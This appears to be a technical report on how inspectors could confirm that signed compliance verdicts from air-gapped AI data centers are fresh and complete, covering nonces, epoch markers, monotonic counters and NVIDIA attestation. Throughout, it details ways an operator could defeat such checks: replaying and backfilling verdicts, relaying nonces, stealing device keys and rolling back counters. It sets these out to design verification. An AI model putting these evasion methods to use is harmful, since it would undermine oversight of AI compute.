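# Freshness and trusted time for compliance verdicts from air-gapped AI facilities

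## What a disconnected facility must prove

A compliance verdict is a short signed statement of whether an AI chip kept an agreed rule during a stated period. The rule might cap the amount of computing used for one model, or ban the training of new models. States that sign an AI agreement could use verdicts to show one another that they are complying, without handing over their models, data or code. Verdicts are hardest to collect from an air-gapped facility, a data center with no network connection to the outside. Nobody abroad can query its chips, so somebody has to carry the verdicts out. By then some are months old, and the people being checked have held them the whole time.

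*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes its names for the two parties from computer security. The Prover, here the state or organisation that runs the facility, tries to show that it complies, whether or not it does. The Verifier is the party that needs convincing, either another government or an international body, and inspectors visit the site on its behalf. The Prover declares what its chips have been doing, and the Verifier checks the declaration at regular intervals. The paper covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Checks on smaller amounts of computing would have to cover far more equipment and be much more precise.

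### The flexHEG proposal

One proposal for taking verdicts from an air-gapped site comes from a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes the device. An AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read all the data and instructions passing in and out. It checks these against the agreed rules and signs claims about the result. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a detection circuit wipes the processor's secret signing key. Processors in many enclosures can also pool their records into a single, more abstract claim, for instance that a model took less than a certain number of operations to train,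 without revealing the exact number. The design would be open source so that all sides could examine it, though whether rival states could ever trust the same chip is disputed.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study, extends the idea to data centers that governments or armed forces use for AI development. Aarne and Petrie think verification may matter even more there than at commercial sites. They write that such a data center could plausibly be air-gapped, with nothing ever leaving its classified side except "minimal, verifiable statements of compliance". They add that if a data center accounts for all or nearly all of its significant work, observers can conclude that no large forbidden job ran there. That conclusion depends on a complete record, so losing even a few verdicts could undermine it.

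Aarne and Petrie point out that devices in one data center provide no information about another that lacks them, and a state could train its forbidden model at a secret site. Better verdicts would not solve this problem. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. A disconnected site might also need someone to carry in firmware updates by hand. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months or so, and would block the AI chip if none arrived.

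Estimates of when such hardware could be ready vary with the approach. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering part of the same study, expects deployment within two to four years if engineers can fit the devices to existing chips fairly easily. If manufacturers have to build them into new chips, it estimates that those chips would take roughly 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the older ones in frontier AI work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years, given serious effort, purpose-built hardware and a computing site that both sides have checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges that the vast majority of the methods it surveys need years of research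 first, but adds that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. States would be least willing to accept that substitute at a classified site.

The proposals leave open whether classified AI data centers of this kind already operate. Aarne and Petrie raise the air-gapped military site as a plausible case but name no existing one. Public reporting up to the end of November 2026 shows no agreement that requires verdicts from such a site. The nearest thing to a forum for such an agreement is the dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House described its purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives much the same account, and both report a separate channel for AI incidents. On the eve of a further summit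 in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. After that summit, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). The Chinese version, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), includes only a general wish to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would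 work in practice.

### One verdict, from the chip to the inspector

A hypothetical facility has 10,000 AI chips, each with its own guarantee processor. Every chip produces one verdict a day, and inspectors come every 90 days, so 900,000 verdicts should be waiting at each visit. The site is large enough to matter under Baker and colleagues' definition and small enough to reason about, but the figures don't come from any treaty. In this example, the rule lets the facility run finished models but not train new ones.

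On day 37 after the last inspection, the guarantee processor attached to AI chip 4,217 tests the chip's workload for signs of training. Research on this test is unfinished. Petrie and Aarne list software that could detect gradient descent, the procedure by which a model learns, from a chip's workload. They estimate that basic checks would take four person-years to develop and sophisticated ones more than ten. At the end of the day, the processor writes a record of the chip's identity, the rule, the period and the result ("kept" or "not kept"), while the detailed measurements stay inside the processor.

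The processor then computes a hash of the record, which is a short string of fixed length (256 bits in the common SHA-256) that can be computed from a file of any length. The same file always yields the same hash, the slightest change yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A hash can therefore stand for a file. The facility can also hand over the hash alone, if it first adds a random number to the record so that outsiders cannot discover the contents by hashing guesses. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment because it fixes what the record contains without revealing it. When the facility later shows the record, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

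The processor then attaches a digital signature to the record. It holds two matching numbers, a private key that never leaves the processor and a public key that anyone may know. It computes the signature, a third number, from the private key and the hash. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the record. Nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the private key, and any change to a signed record makes the check fail.

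An inspector can trace a signature to a particular chip only if they know which chip's key made it. Each processor therefore needs its own private key, called a device key, which it generates or receives during manufacture. The manufacturer or the Verifier records the matching public key in a register beside the chip's serial number. The device key is also used for attestation, in which a device signs a report on its own identity and state, including the firmware it is running. Inspectors need that report because a processor with altered firmware could sign anything.

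On day 90 the inspector arrives with the register, looks up the public key of chip 4,217 and runs the test, which has this form:

Verify(public key, record, signature) = valid or invalid

If the answer is "valid", a holder of the private key signed exactly this record at some time. The inspector can then read the result and go on to the next of the 900,000.

### Five ways to go wrong with good signatures

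The signature test's three inputs do not include the current time or the number of other records that should exist, so an inspector can get a false picture of the site even if every signature is valid.

Suppose first that the records carry no date, only the words "over the past day". Chip 4,217 trains a forbidden model on day 52. The operator discards that day's verdict and substitutes a second copy of the one from day 37. The copy is identical to the original, so it passes the same test. Presenting an old, validly signed message as new is called a replay. A date inside each record would expose this simple replay, but the date needs a trustworthy source. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the design goals of flexHEG, but a clock inside the facility is in the operator's possession for three months at a time.

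A verdict can become stale without anyone cheating. If the chip signs a true, correctly dated verdict on the day of an inspection and the inspector takes it home, that verdict is still the newest evidence the Verifier has about the chip 89 days later, and its signature is still valid. Petrie and Aarne mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 56 days, so a whole run of that kind would fit between two inspections with a month to spare.

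In backfilling, the operator makes records late and presents them as if they were made at the time they describe. Suppose chip 4,217 produces no verdicts from day 40 to day 60 because the operator has disconnected its guarantee processor from the work. On day 88, the operator sets the processor's clock back, feeds it three weeks of harmless activity and collects 21 verdicts, one for each missing day. The right processor has signed them with the right key, and none is a copy. Only their signing times are false, which checking the signatures would not reveal.

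Omitting a verdict is even simpler. The processor correctly signs "not kept" on day 52, and the operator deletes the file. The other 899,999 signatures all pass. Here the inspector can count the verdicts and will notice that one is missing, but only because the two sides agreed on one verdict per chip per day. If the chips issued verdicts only when they ran a large job, the inspector would not know how many to expect. Even with a fixed total, the operator can say that the chip was broken that day.

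A signature helps against only one failure, an answer from the wrong chip. If the operator passes off a verdict from chip 9,001 as one from chip 4,217, the test fails because the register holds a different public key for each chip. This protection lasts only as long as each private key stays on its own chip. Scher and Thiergart identify private key theft as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts a chip's key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Verdicts are open to the same attack. An ordinary computer with chip 4,217's stolen key could sign "kept" every day while the real chip trained any model its owner wanted.

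A verdict can also be false from the start, for instance because the operator has disguised a training job and the guarantee processor misclassifies it. Proving when the verdict was issued would not help in that case. Preventing such errors requires better measurement, which is a separate field of research.

### A state that cheats quietly

How much protection the verdicts need depends on who might attack them. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a covert adversary, who breaks the rules only where it expects to escape detection, from an overt one, who breaks them openly. They assume a covert adversary for treaty verification, since a state that openly defied the treaty would leave nothing to verify. This assumption makes the engineering easier, because chip enclosures only have to show traces of tampering, so that nobody could open many of them unnoticed. An enclosure that disables the chip when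 attacked is necessary only against an owner who no longer cares about being caught.

In other respects the covert state is a formidable opponent. It owns the chips, the building and the power supply, and it has 90 days alone with them between inspections. A company that wanted to cheat its regulator could involve only a few trusted employees, because any employee might talk. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could put hundreds of specialists to work, and its agencies run secret operations routinely. The methods Petrie and Aarne list include flaws in the firmware, physical changes such as resetting a counter, and theft of the keys that authorize the devices.

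The state may also have helped design or manufacture the devices, and could have planted a weakness that is very hard to find afterwards. Aarne and Petrie propose examining a random sample of finished devices, say one in a thousand, in great detail. If n devices have been doctored, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n. They calculate that this is 63 percent for 1,000 doctored devices. The same formula gives about 10 percent for 100, so a Prover who needs only a few doctored chips would probably escape detection.

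The number of chips an operator must compromise depends on what it wants to do. According to Aarne and Petrie, breaking a rule on the development of new models takes many, while a few are enough to misuse a finished model on a small scale, and one may be enough to smuggle a model out. In the running example, a training run like DeepSeek's would occupy 2,048 chips for 56 days, which is 114,688 chip-days, or about 13 percent of the 900,000 verdicts. The operator would have to replay, backfill or lose all of those verdicts, though faster chips would reduce the number. Small violations leave much less evidence, and the definition of large-scale work in Baker and colleagues partly reflects this limit on verification.

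Petrie and Aarne aim to make cheating not worthwhile for most states in most circumstances, rather than to achieve perfect security. They count on random inspections, intelligence services and whistleblowers to add to the risk. A covert cheater will prefer methods that look like bad luck if discovered. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could claim chips diverted to a secret data center had "gone missing", but that this is plausible only if some chips go missing anyway. Interruptions in training offer a similar excuse for missing verdicts. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report on training Llama 3, which recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 485 interruptions between inspections. Not every interruption would prevent a verdict, but an operator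 hiding a verdict could blame its absence on any of them.

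## Proving that an answer is new with nonces and epoch markers

The operator can replay chip 4,217's verdict from day 37 because nothing in it depends on later events. Inspectors can prevent this by asking for an answer that could not have existed before they arrived. This procedure is called challenge and response, and bank cards use a form of it to prove to a terminal that they are genuine. The challenge is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the inspector uses only once.

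### One challenge and its answer

Suppose the inspector wants chip 4,217's verdicts for the past 90 days. The exchange has five steps:

1. At 10:00 by their own watch, the inspector draws a random 128-bit number N and writes it down.
2. The facility's staff take N inside and pass it to the chip's guarantee processor.
3. The processor joins N to its own identity and its stored verdicts, hashes the whole, and signs the hash with its device key.
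4. At 10:05 the staff bring back the verdicts and the signature.
5. The inspector looks up the chip's public key, tests the signature, and checks that the signed message contains N. The inspector then crosses N off so that nobody can use it again.

If the answer passes, the processor signed it between 10:00 and 10:05. Nobody knew the nonce N before 10:00, so the processor could not have signed a message containing it earlier, and the inspector had the answer by 10:05. An answer from an earlier visit would contain a different number and fail.

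The five minutes apply only to the signature. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a device may have produced the values in its report long before it signs them. The document is RFC 9334 from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It gives the example of a device that measures itself at startup and stores the results until it has a network connection and a nonce. A guarantee processor at an air-gapped site would store its results for up to 90 days. If the operator disconnected it from day 40 to day 60 and reconnected it before the visit, it would still answer the inspector's nonce correctly.

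RFC 9334 contains a formula for the age of such a stored value:

age = (time of checking − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time the value was produced)

The inspector measures the first difference, about five minutes, on their own watch. Only the chip can supply the second, which is 53 days for the verdict of day 37. Birkholz and colleagues therefore allow the Verifier to use the formula only if it trusts the device to report such intervals correctly, but in a treaty the parties dispute whether the device can be trusted to do so.

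An inspector could instead ask the processor to test the chip's workload during the visit and sign the new result. Both differences would then be small. But the operator knows about the visit and would have stopped any forbidden job before the inspectors arrived. The chip's state may also change right after the processor signs, as Birkholz and colleagues note, so the result doesn't cover the following hour either.

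### How long a nonce must be

The exchange fails if the operator already holds an answer to N, which could happen if N repeats an earlier nonce. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If an inspector draws n nonces at random, the chance that any two match is roughly n²/2^129. With a separate nonce for each of the 900,000 verdicts, that chance is about 1.2 × 10^−27. After a century of such inspections, n would be about 365 million and the chance about 2 × 10^−22.

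The operator could also try to collect answers in advance by having the processor sign guessed nonces. At 1,000 guesses a second for 90 days, it would collect about 7.8 billion answers. The chance that one of them matches the inspector's nonce is about 2.3 × 10^−29. The same method would work against a 32-bit nonce, because the processor would sign all 4.3 billion possible values in about 50 days.

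These figures assume that the operator cannot predict the numbers. An operator that has tampered with the inspector's laptop may know them in advance, however long they are. Inspectors could throw dice instead, with both sides watching. Fifty throws of an ordinary die have more possible outcomes than a 128-bit number. The hosts also have a reason to watch, since an inspector could hide a message in a number that only looks random.

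### Three sources of freshness

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways for a Verifier to learn when a device produced its evidence: synchronized clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers. In each case, the Verifier estimates that time and compares the age of the evidence with a limit it has set. The methods differ in what they require of a site without a network.

With synchronized clocks, the device includes the date and time in the message it signs. The Verifier subtracts that time from its own and checks that the difference is below the limit. The device needs a clock that agrees with the Verifier's and that the device's owner cannot change. Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a processor, can read only an untrusted clock outside the isolated part. Connected computers can correct their clocks over the network, but at an air-gapped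 site somebody has to do this by hand, and the operator's own staff are the obvious choice.

Nonces work without a clock in the device because the Verifier does all the timekeeping, but every fresh answer needs a round trip. Over a network this takes a fraction of a second, but at an air-gapped site somebody has to carry the nonce in and the answer out. With a visit every 90 days, each chip gives about four fresh answers a year.

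Epoch identifiers are values that a distributor sends at intervals to the devices and to whoever will check their evidence. Each device includes the latest value in what it signs, and only the distributor needs a clock. This is attractive for a classified site because the values travel inwards and nothing has to leave until the next inspection. But the operator controls the last stretch of the route. According to Birkholz and colleagues, an attacker who can alter the values could keep every device in one epoch forever, "effectively freezing time". The distributor can prevent this by signing the values, and suitable numbering reveals any that are missing or reordered. Neither measure protects against delay. If the operator holds back the value for day 52 until day 80, the devices receive it four weeks late and its signature is still valid.

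The methods can also work together. If a device has a tamper-proof clock that does not match the Verifier's, Birkholz and colleagues suggest measuring the difference with a nonce and relying on the device's timestamps afterwards. Inspectors could measure the difference at each visit and use the timestamps for the 90 days between visits. Those timestamps would be only as reliable as the chip's clock between visits.

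### One marker for 10,000 chips

*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a detailed format for epoch identifiers. It is an IETF draft, not yet a standard, and its version of 3 July 2026 expires on 4 January 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. The draft calls the distributor an Epoch Bell and compares its markers to clock ticks. Every device that receives a marker enters the same new epoch.

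The draft defines several types of marker. Some contain a date, either in plain form or in the format of existing time-stamping services. A compact dated type, the epoclet, combines the time with a code computed from a secret key. Any server with the key can check an epoclet without having stored it, so a team of inspectors could check one another's challenges without exchanging lists. An epoch tick is a value without a date, which many devices can share, and an epoch tick list contains several ticks for use in order. Another type is a counter that must increase each time. The Bell must sign every marker, which is essential for dates and counters because anyone can guess tomorrow's date or the next number.

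In the running example, the inspector could issue one epoch tick for the whole facility. The site's internal network would distribute it, and each of the 10,000 processors would sign it together with its own identity and verdicts. The inspector would not have to record which chip received which number, and the hosts would have one incoming number to examine instead of 10,000. The data saving is small, since 10,000 separate nonces take up only 160 kilobytes. A processor can also sign a single hash covering all its stored verdicts, so the inspector checks 10,000 new signatures rather than 900,000.

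A shared marker makes it easier to pass off one chip's answer as another's. For large groups of devices, Birkholz and colleagues therefore recommend that each record tie the marker to the device's identity and, where feasible, to a separate nonce from the Verifier. Signing each answer with the chip's own device key already ties the marker to the device's identity.

Checkers must also decide how long to accept a marker. A short period rejects honest answers that arrive late, but the draft warns that a long one lets a device produce good evidence while it is in a good state and release it later. The draft suggests a period that covers the slowest expected delivery. For daily markers collected at a quarterly inspection, that means 90 days, which gives the operator plenty of time to prepare answers. Whoever holds the Bell's signing key could also issue false markers that look valid, so the Prover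 must not run the Bell.

### What an NVIDIA chip signs

AI chips on the market can already answer a challenge. Red Hat (2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation and has continued it in Blackwell and Rubin. This mode protects data while the chip is processing it. NVIDIA's 2023 white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the procedure for the H100.

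The checking software generates a random nonce of at least 128 bits and sends it to the chip through the driver. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the nonce is part of a request for measurements under SPDM, an industry standard that computer components use to identify themselves to one another. The chip returns a signed report containing the nonce and measurements of its hardware and software.

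The chip signs with an attestation key, which it generates at every full reset. A permanent identity key, which the manufacturer burns into the chip's fuses, signs a certificate for the attestation key. Further certificates link the identity key to NVIDIA. According to the white paper, NVIDIA keeps the public half of each identity key and destroys all its copies of the private half during manufacture. A foreign government would have to trust this claim or find a way to audit it.

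The report shows that a genuine chip with particular firmware answered after the nonce was issued. It does not record what work the chip did on day 52 or any other day. A treaty verdict would have to come from an additional component such as the guarantee processor, which has only been proposed so far.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the checks that the company's software makes on a report. The table shows which of them an inspector could make inside an air-gapped site. It also includes a comparison against the treaty's own register.

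| Check | What the inspector brings | Possible offline? |
|---|---|---|
| The nonce is the right one | A note of the nonce | Yes |
| The signature matches the report | Nothing, as the certificate comes with the report | Yes |
| The certificates lead back to NVIDIA | NVIDIA's root certificate | Yes |
| The measurements match approved firmware and drivers | Reference values for the installed versions | Yes, if downloaded beforehand |
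| NVIDIA has not revoked a certificate | A stored reply from its revocation service | Only as of the date of the reply |
| The chip belongs to this site | The register of chips | Yes |

Reference values are easy to store. NVIDIA signs them, and an IETF wiki page shows how to list and download them by driver or firmware version. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* reads them from a folder on disk. But NVIDIA's software does not work offline as supplied. In the standard setup described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the software compares measurements with reference values on the customer's machine, but it still contacts NVIDIA's services for those values and for revocations.

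Revocation is the harder problem, because NVIDIA may withdraw a certificate at any time, for example after learning that a key was stolen. The software normally sends a second nonce with its query to the revocation service, so that nobody can reuse an old "good" reply, which would lack the new nonce. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* (OCSP is the protocol for these queries) lets the software keep a reply at most until the service's next scheduled update. The white paper acknowledges that local revocation data at air-gapped sites may be out of date. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for such sites, Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. Inspectors would be unwise to rely on a store that the Prover controls, because the Prover could withhold an update that revoked one of its own keys.

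Inspectors could also verify the reports at home. The tool described in NVIDIA's *Command Reference* can collect reports under a user-supplied nonce and save them to a file. Anyone with the file and the nonce can verify the reports later on another computer, using current revocation data. One command collects a report from every chip in a server, so a site with 10,000 chips, eight per server, would need 1,250 commands. However, the files contain device identifiers and software versions, so a classified site might refuse to let them out. The inspectors would then have to verify the reports on site, on a computer that both sides accept, using revocation data from before the trip.

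Inspectors would also need better records than NVIDIA's online service keeps. That service rejects a nonce if the same chip repeats it within 24 hours, and it holds its list of used nonces only in the memory of the server that handled the request. With 90 days between visits, inspectors would have to keep every nonce permanently.

### Nonces issued in advance

One visit every 90 days produces one fresh answer per chip. To get a fresh answer every day, inspectors might leave behind a list of 90 nonces and have the chips use one each day. *Epoch Markers* describes a similar arrangement for devices with slow or intermittent connections. The device receives a list of ticks in advance and uses the next one for each message, while the Verifier tracks the order.

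At an air-gapped site, the operator can read the whole list of 90 nonces on the evening of day 0. That night, it could pass each one to the guarantee processor, run harmless work each time, and store 90 favorable answers. It could then disconnect the processor and train a forbidden model for three months. Every answer would have a valid signature and the right nonce. Labeling a nonce "day 52" doesn't help, because the signature proves only that the answer was made after the operator could first read the nonce. A processor that refused to sign more than one verdict in 24 hours would prevent this, but it would need a reliable timer.

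Sealed envelopes are only a slight improvement. Suppose the inspectors leave 90 numbered envelopes for the staff to open, one each morning. A good seal shows that an envelope has been opened, but not when. All the envelopes should be open by day 90, so inspectors who return then can't tell whether the operator opened them all on the first night. A surprise visit on day 45 would reveal this, since envelopes 46 to 90 should still be closed.

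The Verifier could instead keep the nonces and release each one by telephone or radio on its assigned day. Public random values would serve the same purpose, because nobody can know them before they are published. Or the inspectors could leave a sealed device of their own that displays a new number every morning. If the device computed each number from a secret key and the date, inspectors could recompute them all at home. The operator would have to break into the device or speed up its clock to obtain a number early.

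Delayed release prevents the operator from preparing answers in advance, but the operator can still produce them late. For example, the operator can record the nonce for day 52 and have the processor sign a verdict with it on day 88. Preventing this backfilling requires evidence that the answer already existed on day 52. The next table gives the possible signing dates for a verdict marked "day 52" if the processor has no clock the Verifier trusts.

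| How the operator receives the nonce | Earliest signing date | Latest signing date |
|---|---|---|
| On a readable list left on day 0 | Day 0 | Day 90 |
| In a sealed envelope, with no surprise visit | Day 0 | Day 90 |
| From the Verifier on day 52 | Day 52 | Day 90 |
| From the Verifier on day 52, with the answer or its hash sent out that day | Day 52 | Day 52 |

Proposals for chip licences, permits a chip needs to keep running, also use nonces to prevent replay. But in these proposals, the chip issues the nonce and the regulator has to answer.

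### When another chip answers

A correct answer shows that someone with access to the right key responded in time, but it doesn't show where the key was. Suppose the inspector hands over a nonce in front of a case labeled 4,217. In a relay attack, the staff could send the nonce over a cable to a chip in another building and return with that chip's answer.

Checking an answer against the register of device keys reveals whether the wrong chip signed it, but not whether the right chip has been moved. The operator may have moved the real chip 4,217 to a secret data center and left an empty case in the rack. When the staff relay the nonce to that data center, the chip signs it with the correct key, and the answer passes every test.

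Inspectors therefore have to match the keys to a physical count. Each case should correspond to one key in the register, and each key should produce exactly one valid answer. If the register lists 10,000 chips and the inspectors find 10,300 cases, 300 of them hold unregistered devices. If they find 9,700 cases but receive 10,000 valid answers, 300 answers came from somewhere else. Moving chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors does not help the operator, because the same keys would appear twice.

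Even if the count matches, some cases could be empty, each taking the place of a missing chip. To find them, inspectors could pick cases at random, unplug all cables except the one to their own reader, and issue a new nonce. If the operator had removed 2,048 chips, the number that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, a sample of 20 cases would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one empty case. If it had removed only 100, the chance would be about 18 percent, and inspectors would have to test about 300 cases to reach 95 percent.

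A hidden radio in the case could still relay the nonce after the inspectors had unplugged the cables, so they would need to shield the case during the test. Timing the answer reveals a relay only if it covers a long distance. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a relay to a site 1,000 kilometers away adds at least 10 milliseconds to the round trip. A relay to a room 100 meters away adds about a microsecond, which would be too little to distinguish from normal variation in the chip's signing time.

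All these tests assume that each key exists only inside its own chip. NVIDIA's white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that the H100's protections address, and a state that has its chips to itself for 90 days at a time could attempt them. If it extracted chip 4,217's key, it could replace the chip in its case with a small computer that holds the key. The computer would answer the inspector's nonce on the spot, even with every cable unplugged and the case shielded. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware itself to discover the substitution.

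## Counters that cannot be turned back

A correct answer to a nonce shows that a chip was working on the day of the visit. The inspector also needs to know whether the verdicts supplied with the answer include every verdict the chip has made since the last visit. A monotonic counter can show this without a clock. It is a stored number that can go up but not down, and it keeps its value when the power is off.

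### Numbering the verdicts

Suppose chip 4,217's guarantee processor has a counter that stood at 1,000 when the inspectors last left. Whenever the processor makes a verdict, it adds one to the counter and includes the new number in the record it signs. One verdict a day for 90 days gives the numbers 1,001 to 1,090. If the operator replaces the verdict of day 52 with a second copy of the one from day 37, the inspector finds number 1,037 twice and number 1,052 nowhere. If the operator deletes the day 52 verdict instead, 1,052 is still missing. Renumbering the other verdicts to close the gap would make their signatures fail.

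The operator could also drop verdicts from the end of the series, where no later number reveals the gap. Inspectors can detect this by having the processor sign a nonce together with the counter's current value. If the value was 1,000 at the last visit and is 1,090 now, the processor must have issued 90 verdicts since then. This check works even if chips issue verdicts only when they run a large job.

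A counter shows the order in which verdicts were made but not when or how quickly, so all 90 could have taken 90 days or one hour. It therefore makes backfilling harder but not impossible. If the operator disconnects the processor from day 40 to day 60 and produces the 21 missing verdicts on day 88, they will have higher numbers than the verdicts for days 61 to 87, and the inspector will see that numbers and dates disagree. If the operator instead produces them on the night of day 60, before the regular verdicts resume, the numbers will be in order, and only a date from another source could show that the processor made all 21 in one night.

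Power failures can leave innocent gaps in the numbering. If the processor raises the counter and loses power before it saves the verdict, that number never appears. Saving the verdict first would be worse, because the operator could cut the power before the counter rises and obtain two different verdicts with the same number. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the same problem in servers, where software that finds its counter ahead of its stored data cannot tell a crash from an attack.

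At an inspected site, innocent gaps should be rare. At the failure rate in Meta's report, 10,000 chips would have about 485 interruptions between inspections. If each interruption stops a single chip at a random time of day, and raising the counter and saving the verdict together take one second, the expected number of gaps is 485/86,400, or about one in every 178 inspections. An operator could not plausibly blame power failures for several gaps.

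### Where to keep the number

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss how an AI chip could keep a counter's value when it loses power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but writing to it is slow and wears it out. They suggest counting in ordinary fast memory and copying the value to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough energy for a last copy when the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could round the counter up at every start so that it never reuses a number. Rounding up would leave a gap in the numbering of verdicts at every restart, and the processor would have to sign a record of the numbers it skipped.

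Fuses are much harder to reverse. A fuse bit is a tiny link in the chip that an electric current changes permanently. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning fuses one after another and using the number burnt as the count. Each step uses up a fuse, and Petrie (2024) guesses in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* that an AI chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each daily verdict used one, 100 fuses would last 100 days, barely longer than one inspection interval, but they would last 25 years if only inspections used them. Burning a fuse at each inspection would stop the operator from returning the processor to a state from before that inspection, but not to a later one.

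Many computers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and can also keep counters. *CRISP* (2024), a paper on a storage system with rollback protection, describes TPM counters as slow and short-lived. It reports that similar limits made the counters in Intel's SGX, a type of TEE, impractical. It presents the counter in eMMC storage, a form of flash memory with a replay-protected area, as a better option because that counter lasts much longer and responds faster.

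Some newer laptops have flash chips with built-in counters that follow the RPMC ("replay protected monotonic counter") standard. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) examined RPMC chips from three manufacturers. The counters have 32 bits, so they allow about 4.3 billion steps, and the data sheets give an average of 45 or 80 microseconds per step. At one verdict a day, a counter would not run out for almost 12 million years.

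Several machines can also keep a counter jointly. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) cites ROTE, in which TEEs on several remote machines hold the number. If somebody restores one machine to an earlier state, the others still have the higher value. *CRISP* rates ROTE and a later service, ADAM-CS, as faster than hardware counters but too complex for wide use. The method also assumes that nobody can restore all the machines together. The operator of an air-gapped facility could, because it owns every machine inside. The group would therefore need at least one member that the operator cannot restore, such as a sealed device belonging to the Verifier.

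| Type of counter | Number of steps | Speed and wear | Main weakness at an air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses in the chip | Tens or hundreds, by Petrie's guess | Each fuse works once | Runs out quickly |
| TPM | Limited by wear | Slow and short-lived, according to *CRISP* | Wears out under frequent use |
| RPMC flash | About 4.3 billion | 45 or 80 microseconds per step | The operator can reach the wires to the processor |
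| Group of machines | No fixed limit | Faster than hardware counters, according to *CRISP* | The operator can restore the whole group |

### Why signed storage can still be rolled back

An operator could roll back a counter kept in an ordinary file, even if the processor encrypted and signed the file. Suppose the operator copies the processor's entire storage on the evening of day 51. On day 52 the processor signs verdict 1,052, which reads "not kept". The operator then restores the copy. The processor finds a valid file with the counter at 1,051 and makes a second verdict 1,052, this one favorable. Encryption and signing don't prevent this because the operator never has to read or change the file.

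Researchers use the term "state continuity" for protection against this. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites work on it from Memoir in 2011 to Nimble in 2023. The usual solution is to keep one small number where the attacker cannot restore an old value, and to check everything else against it. PALÆMON, a service described in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), keeps a version number v in its encrypted database and a separate hardware counter c. At startup it checks that v = c and exits if they differ. It then raises c by one before accepting any request, so v stays one behind c while the program runs and must be raised to match before a restart.

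If the counter c and the database's number v are both 7 at startup, c goes to 8 immediately, but v reaches 8 only at the end of the run. If an attacker then restores the database with v = 7, the program won't start. The counter increases once per run rather than once per change, which reduces wear. But a sudden power failure also leaves v at 7, and the program won't start after that either. An air-gapped facility would need somebody with the authority to reset it, and that person could also approve a rollback. Keyfort, a design for small devices in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), still relies on a monotonic counter in the stored state.

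Werling and colleagues tested rollback on nine PCs. Each PC's TPM is a program that runs inside the processor and stores its data, encrypted and protected against changes, on a separate flash chip. The data include a count of failed PIN attempts. On two AMD desktops without RPMC flash, restoring an old copy of the data reset the count. The other seven PCs detected the old copy.

The researchers then defeated RPMC itself on two laptops. On an AMD laptop, the processor did not check that the counter had gone up after sending the command to increase it, so a cheap device on the connecting wires could block the increase. On an Intel laptop with a Winbond flash chip, disturbing the supply voltage exposed the key that authenticates the counter's readings, which let the researchers report any value they liked. By rolling back the count of failed attempts, they cut the longest time needed to guess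 a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours.

None of the companies has committed to repairing the underlying flaws. AMD acknowledged the report but gave no technical assessment, and Winbond is considering a new version of its chip. Microsoft agreed to raise the recommended minimum PIN length to six digits. Werling and colleagues expect that AMD could solve its problem with new firmware that reads the counter back after every increase. The RPMC standard already provides for this. It includes a random value (a nonce) in each request, which a counter on a separate chip also needs so that nobody can replay an old reading.

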